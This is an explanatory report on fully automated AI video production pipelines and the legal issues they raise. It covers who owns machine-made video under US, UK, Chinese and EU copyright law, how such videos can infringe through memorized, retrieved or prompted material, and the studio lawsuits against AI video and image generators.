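# Fully automated video production: copyright, misrepresentation and manipulation

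## What is fully automated video production, and where does human review drop out?

In fully automated video production, software makes a finished video without a person checking the work along the way. Someone types a short instruction, and a chain of artificial intelligence (AI) models writes a script, generates or selects footage, adds narration and music, edits the result and publishes it. This chain is called an automated pipeline, and the person or company that sets it up and publishes its videos is the operator.

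In ordinary video production, several people check the work before it reaches an audience. A script editor queries a claim, a lawyer asks who owns a clip, and a producer watches the final cut and decides whether it is released. Human review means a person examining a video before publication with the power to change or stop it. A fully automated pipeline has no such review, which affects who owns the video, whether it infringes other people's rights, how it portrays people and events, and who is responsible for any harm.

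Fully automated video production is a recent technology that combines video generators with language-model agents. A video generator is a model that turns text or a still picture into moving footage. *One Sentence, One Drama* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual length of a clip at five to fifteen seconds. Longer videos need planning, which agents do by choosing a step, calling another program to carry it out, inspecting the result and choosing again. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the harness, which is the software that gives an agent tools, keeps the project's records, and enforces budgets and stopping rules.

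### From brief to finished file

One Sentence, One Drama, a research system from universities in Singapore and China, clearly shows the sequence from a one-line brief to a complete short drama. A language model expands the brief into a story, deciding the plot, characters and dialogue. It takes its pacing from 1,102 existing short-drama scripts and searches the web for facts where the plot touches law, medicine or history. Three language models then criticize the draft and a fourth settles their disagreements, for at most three rounds. A writer, a researcher and a script editor used to make these decisions.

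The software then plans the shots. It splits each scene into clips and decides the framing, props, dialogue and where everyone stands, which is a director's work. Early mistakes carry forward from here because, as Fan and colleagues point out, changing an event can invalidate several scenes, while changing a camera angle leaves the story intact.

To keep faces and rooms the same from clip to clip, the system makes a 360-degree reference image of each location and reference images of each character from several angles. An operator can also supply portraits. On a conventional production, this step is casting, and a producer or lawyer would collect signed consent. According to Fan and colleagues, current systems leave it to the user to determine whether a person whose likeness is in the project files agreed to its reuse.

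The pipeline then needs footage, which the systems of 2026 get in three ways. *One Sentence, One Drama* generates it by sending an opening frame and a text prompt for each clip to Kling, a commercial video generator. *VideoAgent* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) re-cuts material that the user supplies. It writes a description of each planned shot, converts the description and the stored frames into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and picks the footage whose numbers are closest. This calculation doesn't consider who owns the clip, which is the first thing a clearance lawyer would ask. One of the demonstrations is a Spider-Man montage cut to the beat of a song, though the developers say they used film and television material for research only. *WeVisCut* (Mu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, starts with a finished narration, which it is not allowed to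 rewrite, and searches for existing pictures to go with it.

The third way mixes the two. *FRAMEWORKERS* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can generate new shots or work from a video that the user provides. A controlling model, the Director, selects the steps each request needs and keeps an editable list of the remaining tasks. When a step fails, the system rewrites the rest of the list, whereas a human crew would have consulted the producer. The developers deliberately broke 991 plans or rejected their intermediate results, and the system repaired 96.7 percent of them.

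Speech synthesis supplies the narration. VideoAgent can clone a voice from a recording, swap faces and re-time lips, so even a re-cut video may contain much that no camera recorded. Its test instructions include a request to change what the speaker says, in the same voice, while leaving the video's pictures unchanged.

In One Sentence, One Drama, music is the only step that still involves a legal judgment. To reduce copyright risk, a model picks the music from a purpose-built library of 8,122 tracks, mainly royalty-free or commercially usable. People made the legal judgment once, when they built the library, and do not repeat it for each video.

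Editing comes last. Models trim the clips, choose the transitions, balance the music against the speech and join everything into one file. At this point, some pipelines also embed a watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect.

### The decision to release

The remaining decision, normally a producer's, is whether the video is good enough to release. In *One Sentence, One Drama*, other models inspect the text, the opening frames and the finished clips, and a failed item gets up to three new attempts. If it still fails, the system keeps the best-scoring candidate and continues, with no option to refuse it as a human reviewer could. The developers' own content rules are also narrow. One is an instruction to the script model to avoid gory imagery, and another replaces about 30 high-risk words in the dialogue. For everything else, the system relies on the filters inside the commercial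 generators.

WeVisCut applies a different, stricter check and will not assemble a video while a shot, the narration or the background music is missing. Its designers treat quality warnings separately from missing parts, so the check confirms that the parts exist but not that they are right. Fan and colleagues find the same gap across the field, where criteria for accepting a finished work remain undeveloped and a harness has no reliable basis for deciding when a production is ready for delivery.

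These systems produce a video file, and publishing it automatically takes little extra engineering. The operator can send the file straight to a platform's upload interface or watch it first. The same software allows both, so whether production is fully automated depends on what the operator chooses to do at this last step.

### Success rates and costs

Developers report high success rates, but the rates measure different things. Mu and colleagues ran WeVisCut on 100 tasks, five times each, and 96.7 percent of the attempts produced a playable, sufficiently complete video with audible narration. On a separate measure of whether the pictures supported the narration, the system scored 74.6 out of 100. Its developers say it needs better footage retrieval and a wider range of templates.

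VideoAgent's headline figure, 87 to 95 percent, is the share of editing plans that an AI judge accepted, not of finished videos. When Zhou and colleagues compared AI judges with human labels on 30 plans, the judges tended to approve too many. When Mu and colleagues ran VideoAgent on the WeVisCut tasks, it delivered a complete video 88.7 percent of the time and scored 65.2 for the match between pictures and words.

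FRAMEWORKERS reports the most striking completion rate, but it comes from the weakest test. All 204 runs finished with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 62 percent with the older GPT-4o, but these runs used placeholder files instead of generated ones. Li and colleagues made real videos for only two sets of 20 cases, because complete productions are expensive to run. Human raters gave the videos in the story set 3.21 out of 5. The developers acknowledge that they have not yet shown the system to be robust across the full range of requests real users would make.

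One Sentence, One Drama gives no comparable success rate. The system produced a drama for each of 50 prompts, about 239 minutes in all, but clips can stay in after failing review. AI judges scored the dramas 4.62 out of 5 for narrative coherence and 3.52 for whether characters kept their places from one clip to the next.

Viewers rate some automated videos nearly as highly as human-made ones. In the VideoAgent study, 26 participants gave its output an average of 3.7 and human-made videos 3.9. They scored consistency, sound quality and variety of scenes, but not accuracy or licensing, so the study cannot show what a fact-checker or a lawyer would have caught. The developers acknowledge that the output can be no better than the source footage and that people could use the system to make misleading content.

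The costs vary even more than the success rates. Shi and colleagues estimate that a finished minute costs $25 to $27 with retries and about $17 without, and that a ten-minute drama takes 74 to 90 minutes to produce. For comparison, they cite one platform's rates of $293 to $732 a minute for professional short dramas, and about $1,464 a minute for live action. Re-cutting footage is far cheaper than generating it. Mu and colleagues estimate that a finished minute costs $0.09 with WeVisCut and $0.58 with VideoAgent.

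The relative cost of human review depends on those prices. A reviewer paid $15 an hour costs 25 cents for each minute of video watched once. That adds about one percent to the price of a generated drama but nearly quadruples the price of a WeVisCut video. If operators try to minimize costs, the pressure to drop human review will be strongest for videos made from existing footage, which somebody usually already owns.

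### Automated and assisted production

AI-assisted production uses many of the same tools as fully automated production, but under human direction. Fan and colleagues compare two editing systems that illustrate the difference. In LAVE, a person guides each action on the editing timeline and can reject an edit. In EditDuet, a second model critiques the cut and the first revises it, without a person present to reject the result.

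Human review can also be partial. Shi and colleagues list limited human involvement among the weaknesses of their system, and suggest that a future version could accept high-scoring clips, regenerate low-scoring ones and send borderline cases to a person. A video made that way would be hard to classify, because someone would have seen parts of it, but perhaps nobody would have watched it all.

It is hard to establish how common each kind is in film studios, advertising and social video, partly because a finished file doesn't show who checked it. Mu and colleagues faced a similar problem when they collected 3,750 finished videos from the Chinese site Bilibili as training material, and had to reconstruct the editing decisions because the files did not record them. For short drama, the popularity of tools gives a rough signal. Xiao Yun Que, a commercial product from ByteDance, drew about 1.22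 million visits a month as of December 2025. But Shi and colleagues, whose system competes with it, report that Xiao Yun Que and the open-source tool Toonflow often require manual involvement, so much of that use is probably assisted. Judging from prices, full automation makes the most economic sense for cheap social video made in large volumes, where paying someone to watch a video costs more than making it, but prices don't show how common full automation is.

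### The video models in use, and the end of Sora

The video generators these systems use change quickly. Shi and colleagues name several commercial models, including Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, ByteDance's Seedance and Google DeepMind's Veo. Their own system runs on Kling's third version, and Xiao Yun Que runs on Seedance 2.0. HunyuanVideo and Wan are open models, which operators can download and run on their own machines. FRAMEWORKERS used HunyuanVideo for its real test videos.

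OpenAI's Sora still appears on many such lists, but in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue the generator, six months after launching a standalone app for it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). OpenAI's partnership with Disney also ended. Disney had agreed to license characters including Mickey Mouse and Cinderella for use in Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. Findings about Sora's output or safeguards may therefore not hold for the models that operators use now.

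### The parties

Suppose someone runs a history channel with an automated pipeline. That person is the operator, the company that built the video generator is the model provider, and the site that hosts the channel is the platform. If the pipeline copies a clip from a documentary, the documentary's owner is a rights holder. If a video includes a politician's face and cloned voice, the politician is the person depicted. Whoever watches the video is the viewer. One company can fill several roles. For example, ByteDance makes Seedance, sells Xiao Yun Que and runs the video platform Douyin.

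The rights holder's claim usually rests on copyright, the exclusive right, for a limited time, to copy, adapt, distribute and publicly show an original work. Copyright belongs at first to the author or, in some cases, the author's employer. It protects the particular expression in a work, such as its words, pictures and sounds, but not the underlying facts or ideas.

Producers of conventional videos often ask the rights holder and the person depicted for permission, so both learn of the video before it is released. When an automated pipeline produces the video, they may not learn of it until it is already public.

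## Who owns a video that no human made?

In the United States, probably nobody owns the copyright in a video that an automated pipeline makes from a typed topic. The courts have held that the author of a copyrighted work must be a human being. Under this human authorship requirement, copyright protects only the expression that a person determined. Anyone may copy the rest of the video, unless the pipeline took it from somebody else's work.

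Few videos are made entirely by a person or entirely by software. An operator may write the script and have the software generate the pictures, or let the software do everything and then recut the result. Courts have only begun to address the difficult question of how much a person must contribute for copyright to apply.

### The US rule

The leading case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the author. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal.

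The judges relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a later case, they pointed out that copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, that a widow, widower or child can exercise some of a dead author's rights, and that applicants must state the author's nationality or domicile. These provisions don't make sense for a machine. Other appeals courts had rejected copyright claims involving a wildflower garden and a monkey that took photographs.

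In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Thaler asked the Supreme Court whether copyright could cover AI output "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution" by a person. The court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026, *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright*). The refusal leaves the appeals court's decision standing but is not a Supreme Court ruling on the question.

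Thaler claimed no human contribution to the picture, but most operators could claim at least a prompt. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*, a commentary by the law firm Munck Wilson, addresses when a person's prompting is enough for copyright, which his case left open.

In a January 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not make someone an author. According to the summary in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright can still cover a person's own work where it remains perceptible in the output, and a person's creative arrangement or modification of what the machine produced. People who use AI as an aid keep the copyright in the parts they made.

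The objection to prompts is that they supply ideas, not expression. The US Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. Someone who asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style supplies a subject and a style, but the software chooses the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. US courts had already treated human commissions the same way. In separate cases, they held that a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the code, and that a builder who gave an architect's firm a thumbnail sketch and approved the finished drawings was not an author of the drawings.

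A person can be the author of a work without physically making it. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a case in which a man assembled maps and directed a printer in specific detail. The court held that he could be the author because the printer only had to transcribe what he had already expressed. Authorship of an automated video therefore depends partly on whether, at each step, the software transcribes a person's expression or generates the expression itself.

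### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

The main test of whether prompting makes someone an author is the case of Jason Allen, who won a state art competition in 2022 with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. He applied to register the copyright as sole author and did not mention AI. The examiner had seen press coverage of the picture and asked how he had made it.

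Allen replied that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned a grid of four pictures. He picked one, asked for variations on it, and eventually accepted a result, which he retouched in Photoshop and enlarged with other software. He described the kinds of prompt he had used, covering the subject, tone, colors, composition and style, but would not disclose the wording because, he said, that could be like explaining a magic trick.

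The US Copyright Office offered to consider registering Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the picture that Midjourney had generated. He refused, lost two requests for reconsideration and sued in federal court in Colorado.

Allen's motion, as described in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), cites the Supreme Court's statement that even a slight amount of creativity is enough for copyright. It presents his 600-plus prompts as creative decisions toward a particular mental image. Allen also cites the Supreme Court's 1884 ruling that Napoleon Sarony was the author of a portrait he had taken, although a camera formed the image. He argues that using a machine shouldn't defeat his claim either. He also accuses the Copyright Office of policing artists' methods.

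Allen also answers the objection that he couldn't predict what Midjourney would draw. Photographers often benefit from luck, and in 1951 an appeals court remarked that an engraver whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the accident as his own.

The U.S. Copyright Office replies that effort is irrelevant. An art collector who rejects many attempts before accepting a painting does not become the painter. On this view, the 624 rounds count against Allen, because they show that he had to keep trying until the software happened to produce something he liked. The Office adds that the engraver at least made his slip himself.

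The Office also reads the photography case differently. Sarony posed his subject, chose the costume and draperies, and arranged the light, so those features came from him. A photographer does not own what he merely records. In a 2013 case about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders, the court held that copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church behind them. The Office says that, by the same reasoning, Allen does not own the figures, dresses and lighting that Midjourney supplied when he asked for a certain tone or era.

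The Office cited Midjourney's own instructions as evidence of how little prompts controlled. In them, the company warned users that the software would randomize anything they left out of a prompt, and that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. A single prompt for a green ceramic owl pitcher produced twelve quite different pitchers.

The pitchers are good evidence about short prompts but weaker evidence about Allen's, which may have been much more specific. He kept his prompts secret, though, and so gave up the best way to show that they were. His point about luck also has some force, since street photographers aren't expected to plan every passer-by. But they do choose where to stand and when to press the shutter, and it is hard to find an equivalent in Allen's account apart from choosing among finished pictures. Even that choice may not be enough, since he concedes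 in his own motion that picking a shell off a beach may not make it yours.

The court could also decide the case without saying how much prompting is enough for authorship. The Office refused registration because Allen would not disclaim the Midjourney image, so a judge could uphold the refusal by finding only that he did not author all of it. Courts defer to agencies on the facts, which helps the Office, but judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

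The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

A win for Allen would do little to help the operator of a fully automated pipeline. Allen's claim depends on his having looked at hundreds of pictures and decided after each one what to ask for next. In *One Sentence, One Drama*, other models look at the output and make the choices, and the person contributes only the brief.

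The answer may differ for someone who directs revisions shot by shot. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that Allen's case does not concern the newer models, released from early 2025, that let a user edit an image step by step in plain English. With the version he used, Allen could only accept a whole picture or reject it and try again. An operator who tells a video agent to move the camera left, keep the actor and change the coat has more control than Allen had, but nobody yet knows whether it is enough for copyright.

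### Where registrations draw the line

The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material by January 2025, and a year later it put the number in the thousands. These registrations cover only the human contribution.

The US Copyright Office can register some parts of a work and exclude others, as it did with *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova. Kashtanova wrote the text and generated the pictures with Midjourney, using hundreds or thousands of prompts. When the Office learned how the pictures were made, it replaced the original registration with a narrower one that covers the text and the selection and arrangement of pictures and words on each page, but not the pictures as Midjourney made them.

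In January 2025 the Office went further and registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image by Kent Keirsey. Keirsey generated a picture and then regenerated chosen regions of it one by one. The registration covers the selection, coordination and arrangement of the parts, although AI made every part.

Like the comic book, a film is made of separate parts arranged in order. Under the Office's approach, a person who selects and arranges AI-generated shots can own the copyright in the edit but not in the shots. In a fully automated pipeline, software also does the editing, so no one can claim copyright in the edit either.

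### One history video, made three ways

Suppose an operator types "the Great Fire of London, ten minutes" and a pipeline publishes the resulting video before anyone watches it. Under the Office's approach, copyright does not cover anything the software made, including the script, pictures, synthetic narration and order of the shots. It does not cover the typed topic either, because that is only an idea. Anyone may upload the same file to another channel, translate it, or use its shot of a burning street in an advertisement. They would still need permission for any copyrighted material taken from elsewhere, such as a licensed music track or a documentary clip.

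An operator who watches the video before release and approves it unchanged is unlikely to become its author, just as the builder did not become an author by approving someone else's work. The review might still catch an error or a stolen clip.

If the operator writes the ten-minute script and the pipeline does everything else, copyright covers the script as soon as it is written. If the synthetic voice reads it word for word, the software is transcribing, much as the printer did with the maps, and the operator's words remain perceptible in the video. A rival who uploads the whole video therefore copies the script and infringes. But the rival may keep all the pictures and replace the narration with a new one. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so the new narration may include the dates, the causes of the fire and its start in a bakery.

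In this version, what the operator owns depends partly on the software. WeVisCut leaves the operator's text intact. If a system expands or polishes the draft, the operator keeps only the passages that are still recognizably theirs. Detailed shot descriptions in the script are protectable as writing, but they work as prompts when software turns them into pictures, and the Office would probably treat those pictures as the machine's work.

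In the third version, the same operator re-edits the finished video. They cut a third of the shots, move the king's arrival to the opening, hold on one face while the narrator lists the losses, and paint smoke into the sky. Copyright now also covers the selection and order of the shots, and the painted smoke if it is creative enough. A rival who copies the video, or a long stretch of it with the editing intact, infringes even if they remove the sound, though copying one shot that the operator didn't alter is still not infringement. Trimming a few silences would probably add no protection, because the changes themselves need some creativity.

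### Other countries

An operator in Britain may own more of the first version. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives 50 years of protection to literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author, and treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for a work's creation as its author. For a script or a still picture, that could be the operator, though the model provider arguably made arrangements too.

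British law also protects a film as a recording, without requiring originality, and counts the person who arranged for its making among its authors. An operator therefore has a reasonable claim to the finished file. The right is narrow because it covers copying the recording itself, not making a similar film. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the British government favored removing the separate provision on computer-generated works unless there was evidence of its value, but removing that provision alone would not affect the film right.

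Chinese courts have ruled both ways on whether copyright protects AI-generated images. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected a picture of a young woman made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, because the user had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings until the picture matched what he wanted. Allen is making a similar argument in Colorado. A court in Zhangjiagang later refused to protect AI images of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because the claimant could not show enough original human input. Both rulings depended on what the claimant could show about how the images were made, so they conflict less than they appear to.

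For copyright protection in the European Union, a work must be the author's own intellectual creation, reflecting free and creative choices. The Court of Justice has applied this standard to a portrait photograph, citing choices such as the pose, background and lighting. Member states themselves apply the standard to AI. Italy amended its copyright law in 2025 to cover works made with the help of AI tools if they result from the author's intellectual work. Guidance from the Trento Chamber of Commerce in Italy links more detailed prompts, describing subject, style, colors and emotions, with a greater human contribution. This gives prompting more weight than the US position does.

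In Italy, the Court of Genoa refused on 6 November 2026 to stop a line of trading cards, stickers and figures based on "Italian brainrot", a family of AI-made cartoon creatures that spread through social video in 2025. The judge found that the claimants, a French rights company and two creators, had not shown that they probably had a copyright. The Tokyo Ticker, relying on press accounts of the order, reports that the main evidence was a reconstructed ChatGPT session of about fifteen minutes, with six prompts and a seventh whose result the creator discarded. The decision is interim, and a claim of unfair competition remains for a full trial.

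The judge did not hold that six prompts can never be enough. The session had some value as circumstantial evidence, but the claimants' unsigned list of characters and unproven account of the process did not supply the missing proof. Coraggio (2026), in *Il caso degli Italian Brainrot creati con l'AI*, concludes that creating is no longer enough and that people must be able to prove they are the authors. If nobody intervened in a pipeline, even an excellent log of every step would only prove the lack of human intervention.

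EU law also gives film producers a separate right in the first recording of a film, with no test of originality. It is unsettled how this right applies to footage that no camera recorded.

### Copying, registration and takedowns

An operator in the United States therefore has a weak claim against copiers. A rival channel can repost an entire catalog of first-version videos, including the adverts, without infringing the operator's copyright. Writing the scripts helps less than it seems to if a rival can replace the narration cheaply. With a tool as cheap as WeVisCut, a ten-minute replacement would cost about a dollar. A model provider may promise the operator ownership of the output by contract, but it can only pass on rights that exist.

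The owner of a US work generally has to apply to register it and get a decision from the U.S. Copyright Office before suing. The applicant must disclaim any AI-made material that is more than trivial. A brief statement is enough, and the Office does not ask for a list of tools or the proportion each one produced. An operator with hundreds of videos will find it harder to know what a person contributed to each one than to write the statement.

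Leaving out the disclosure is risky. A registration certificate creates a presumption that the copyright is valid and that the facts in the certificate are true, so an opponent has good reason to look for a false statement in it. In a 2023 case in New Mexico, a court invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material someone else had made. The Office learned about Allen's use of Midjourney only because the picture became famous, and most history videos won't become famous.

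Automated video makes takedown notices easier to misuse. In the United States, a rights holder can have a platform remove a copy by sending a notice that includes a statement of good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. No court examines the claim first, and the file does not show whether a person wrote any of it. An operator can therefore send notices about a video that nobody owns, and platforms may remove other people's lawful copies. A sender who knowingly misrepresents an infringement can be liable for damages, but an operator who sincerely believes they own whatever their channel produces has not done so knowingly.

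The person who posted the copy can object to a takedown notice, and the platform will normally restore the copy unless the sender of the notice sues. To sue over a US work, the sender would have to seek registration and disclose how the video was made. This process can correct a bad claim, but only if the person who posted the copy knows enough to object.

In November 2025, one of the companies behind the Roblox game *Steal a Brainrot* asked a California court to rule that Mementum, a French company that represents brainrot creators, had no copyright in the character Tung Tung Tung Sahur. WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* reports that the character's creator made him in 15 minutes with seven prompts. Steven Stein, a lawyer for Mementum, replies that a drawing made in 30 seconds could be copyrightable too. That is true, but the objection to prompts is that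 the AI, rather than the person prompting it, determines how the drawing looks.

Mementum then countersued under trademark law, which protects signs that identify where goods come from, regardless of who drew them. It also promised not to sue over copyright for specified uses of the characters and asked the judge to dismiss the copyright part of the case as moot. GamesBeat's *The battle over Tung Tung Tung Sahur* reports that Mementum has already licensed the character to Epic Games for *Fortnite* and that the judge set a hearing for 23 September 2026 on which claims could go ahead. Mark McKenna, a law professor at UCLA, told WNYC that using trademark law to avoid the hard copyright questions is a misuse, though he thinks the character has a chance at copyright.

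An operator with a recurring AI-made host could try the same approach. A trademark might stop a rival from passing off videos as the operator's, but it would not normally stop someone from copying an episode under a different name.

### Should copyright cover machine-made work?

The best argument for protection is that fewer people may fund generated dramas if they can't stop others from copying them. A ten-minute drama costs $250 or more to make, and a rival can copy it for free. The present rule also rewards concealment, because an applicant who doesn't mention AI gets a registration that looks complete, while one who discloses it gets a narrower one.

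The U.S. Copyright Office considered more than 10,000 public comments and found that the case for new protection had not been made. Its director, Shira Perlmutter, said that protecting expression determined by a machine would undermine copyright's constitutional goals. The US Constitution allows copyright in order to promote progress by giving authors a reason to create. A model doesn't need a reason to create, though its operator may. But automated videos are already plentiful without copyright protection, and the cheapest ones cost so little to make that operators have little investment to recover.

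Owning generated pictures is also more dangerous than owning photographs was, because of the volume. One operator could own thousands of new pictures a day, and other people using the same model would keep producing similar ones. Independent creation is a defense to a copyright claim, but it is expensive to prove against somebody who sends notices automatically.

On present evidence, the case against full copyright is stronger, at least for cheap video. That case would weaken if producers of expensive automated drama began to abandon projects because of copying, though they can already get some protection by having a person write the script or edit the footage. If lawmakers wanted to help these producers, a short-lived right against copying the actual file, like the British film right, would deal with the mirror channel without giving anyone a claim over similar pictures.

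## When does an automated video infringe someone else's copyright?

In the United States, a video infringes copyright if it takes enough protected expression from someone else's work without permission or a legal defense. The operator of an automated pipeline can be liable for what the software copied, even if they hold almost no rights in the video and didn't know about the copying. The rights holder may be the first person to notice the copying if the pipeline is fully automated.

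### The US test

A rights holder who sues must prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected expression. To prove copying, they usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the resemblance is too close to be a coincidence. They must also show substantial similarity, meaning that the new work takes enough of the old one's protected expression to infringe. Courts disregard facts, ideas and stock scenes in this comparison. Any film about the Great Fire of London may show a street in flames, but copyright protects a documentary's reconstruction of the bakery, with its particular dialogue and camera work.

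It is harder to judge whether an operator had access to the original work when a model made the pictures. The operator may truthfully testify that they never saw a documentary, even though the model was trained on it. US courts have not settled whether that training counts as access by the operator. If it doesn't, operators could defeat many claims by remaining unaware of the works they are accused of copying.

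Training records could show whether a model had access to the copyrighted work. On 29 September 2026, a judge in the Hollywood studios' lawsuit against Midjourney approved a procedure for handing over such records. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026), Midjourney must copy all the image and video data behind versions 4 to 8 of its models into storage that the studios' lawyers control. An operator who rents a model normally has no such records to check.

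Copyright can also protect a character apart from any particular film. In a 2015 case about replicas of the Batmobile, a federal appeals court held that copyright protects characters that have a physical form as well as a concept, stay recognizable from one appearance to the next, and are especially distinctive, and that the Batmobile qualified. A generated video that puts Batman in a new scene can therefore infringe by copying the character, even if it doesn't reproduce a frame of any existing film.

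A generic caped hero isn't distinctive enough for copyright protection, and some famous characters are partly free to use. The US copyright in *Steamboat Willie* expired at the start of 2024, so anyone may use Mickey Mouse as he looked in that 1928 film, but not the features Disney added in works that are still protected. A model prompted for "Mickey Mouse" may produce a version with those protected features.

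Anyone who makes or publishes an infringing copy can be liable for direct infringement, even if they didn't intend to infringe. In 1976 a judge held that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed an earlier song, "He's So Fine", while accepting that he had copied it subconsciously. Not knowing what the software copied doesn't excuse the operator of an automated system either. Intent does affect damages, and it matters more for secondary liability, which is responsibility for someone else's infringement.

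### What the generator reproduces

An automated pipeline can copy through its generator, script, retrieved footage or music. A generator copies when it reproduces training material it has memorized, instead of only using patterns learned from that material. Most of the evidence concerns still images. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) describes experiments in which image models replicated details at pixel level, particularly when the training set was small or repeated the same content. Similar results are likely for video, but the added dimension of time makes them harder to study.

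Memorization, in which a model reproduces material it was trained on, is easy to miss because nothing alerts the user, the model's owner or the copyright holder. *Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives examples in which the image generator Stable Diffusion reproduced a whole training picture, and others in which it reproduced only part of one, such as the background.

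Image and video models can generate a copyrighted character even when the prompt doesn't name it. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on popular characters from several studios and countries, and found that two generic keywords were sometimes enough. For example, "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. A pipeline making a history of video games could easily write such a prompt, and a filter that looks only for names would miss it. The paper also found that rewriting users' prompts, a safeguard used by OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, was not enough on its own to prevent this.

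These results don't show how often ordinary prompts produce protected characters, because He and colleagues chose famous characters and searched for words that would trigger them. A prompt about gardening or tax law is much less likely to produce one. Newer models may also behave differently.

The pipeline can also introduce a protected character by giving the generator a picture of one to animate. Chowdhury and Tonmoy (2026), in *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos*, distinguish this from memorization and describe it as relatively underexplored. They collected five pictures of each of 50 copyrighted concepts, made an opening frame from each picture, and animated it. A simple image-matching program flagged 138 of the 139 resulting videos in its test set, which suggests that animation largely preserves a character's face, costume and colors. This result doesn't show how often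 generators copy unprompted, since the researchers deliberately supplied the protected pictures.

Many pipelines, including *One Sentence, One Drama*, reuse reference images of characters across scenes. If the first image of a character resembles a protected character, the resemblance carries into every scene, and consistency checks help preserve it.

### Scripts, clips and music

A script can infringe before the software makes any pictures. Copyright owners control adaptations of their stories, so an adaptation needs permission even if it changes the wording or the medium. *FilmWorld* (Zuo, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that turns a story of about 1,000 to 3,000 English words into a film of 5 to 30 minutes. The paper scores the films partly on fidelity to the source. If the story is still in copyright and unlicensed, a higher score for fidelity means the film has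 taken more of it.

A one-line brief can lead to the same problem. "An orphan at a school for wizards" is only an idea, but a language model may add a scarred hero, four rival houses and a ball game played on broomsticks, and the combination could be close enough to *Harry Potter* to infringe.

Copying is easiest to prove when a video uses retrieved clips, because the footage is usually identical to the original. US law has no rule that using a few seconds is always safe. Courts consider how much of a work somebody took and how important that part was. An operator who published something like VideoAgent's Spider-Man montage would need permission from the film's owner and the song's owners, unless fair use applied.

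Most recorded songs have two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. In the United States, newly generated sounds that imitate a recording don't infringe the copyright in the recording, but they can infringe the composition if they copy its melody. Audio models also memorize training material and can reproduce it. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) identifies very detailed prompts and repeated training material as two main causes. Its method reduced the copying in an open model without a large loss of sound quality, but a commercial music generator may not use it.

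A music library is safer if its licenses cover the intended use. The library used in *One Sentence, One Drama* is mostly, but not entirely, cleared for such use, so an operator would still need to check some tracks.

### The studios' lawsuits

Film studios have sued two companies whose models generate pictures or video, and threatened a third. In the suits, the studios object mainly to what the models produce, though they also allege unlawful training. No court has yet decided at trial whether the outputs infringe.

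The case closest to automated video is against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued in California in September 2025. On 22 May 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case, finding that the studios had plausibly claimed that Hailuo's near-perfect likenesses of their characters amounted to both direct and secondary infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that MiniMax infringed.

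Disney and Universal sued Midjourney on 11 June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. One example in the Disney and Universal complaint is the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie" (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*). The two suits are now a single case.

Midjourney responds that its software learns patterns and techniques from pictures, as artists do, and creates new work from a user's prompt. The company also argues that it can't actively police tens of millions of users and that the studios could have sent takedown notices. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) describes these arguments and lawyers' disagreement about them.

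The comparison with artists is more persuasive about training than about output. An artist who learned to draw by watching *Star Wars* may still need permission to sell pictures of Darth Vader. The argument about users is stronger, because a user, not Midjourney, chose to ask for Chewbacca. The studios reply that the company already filters gore and adult content and could filter their characters too. But Yelena Ambartsumian, an intellectual-property lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that working out whether a picture infringes is not so simple. A filter based on characters' names would block parodies as well as copies.

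Another lawyer, Randall McCarthy, pointed out that a generated picture may be only a draft, which the user could change before using it. "It's never been the law that you're guilty of infringement before you're done painting," he said. This point may help a model provider whose customers edit the output, but it doesn't help the operator of a fully automated pipeline, which publishes the output unchanged.

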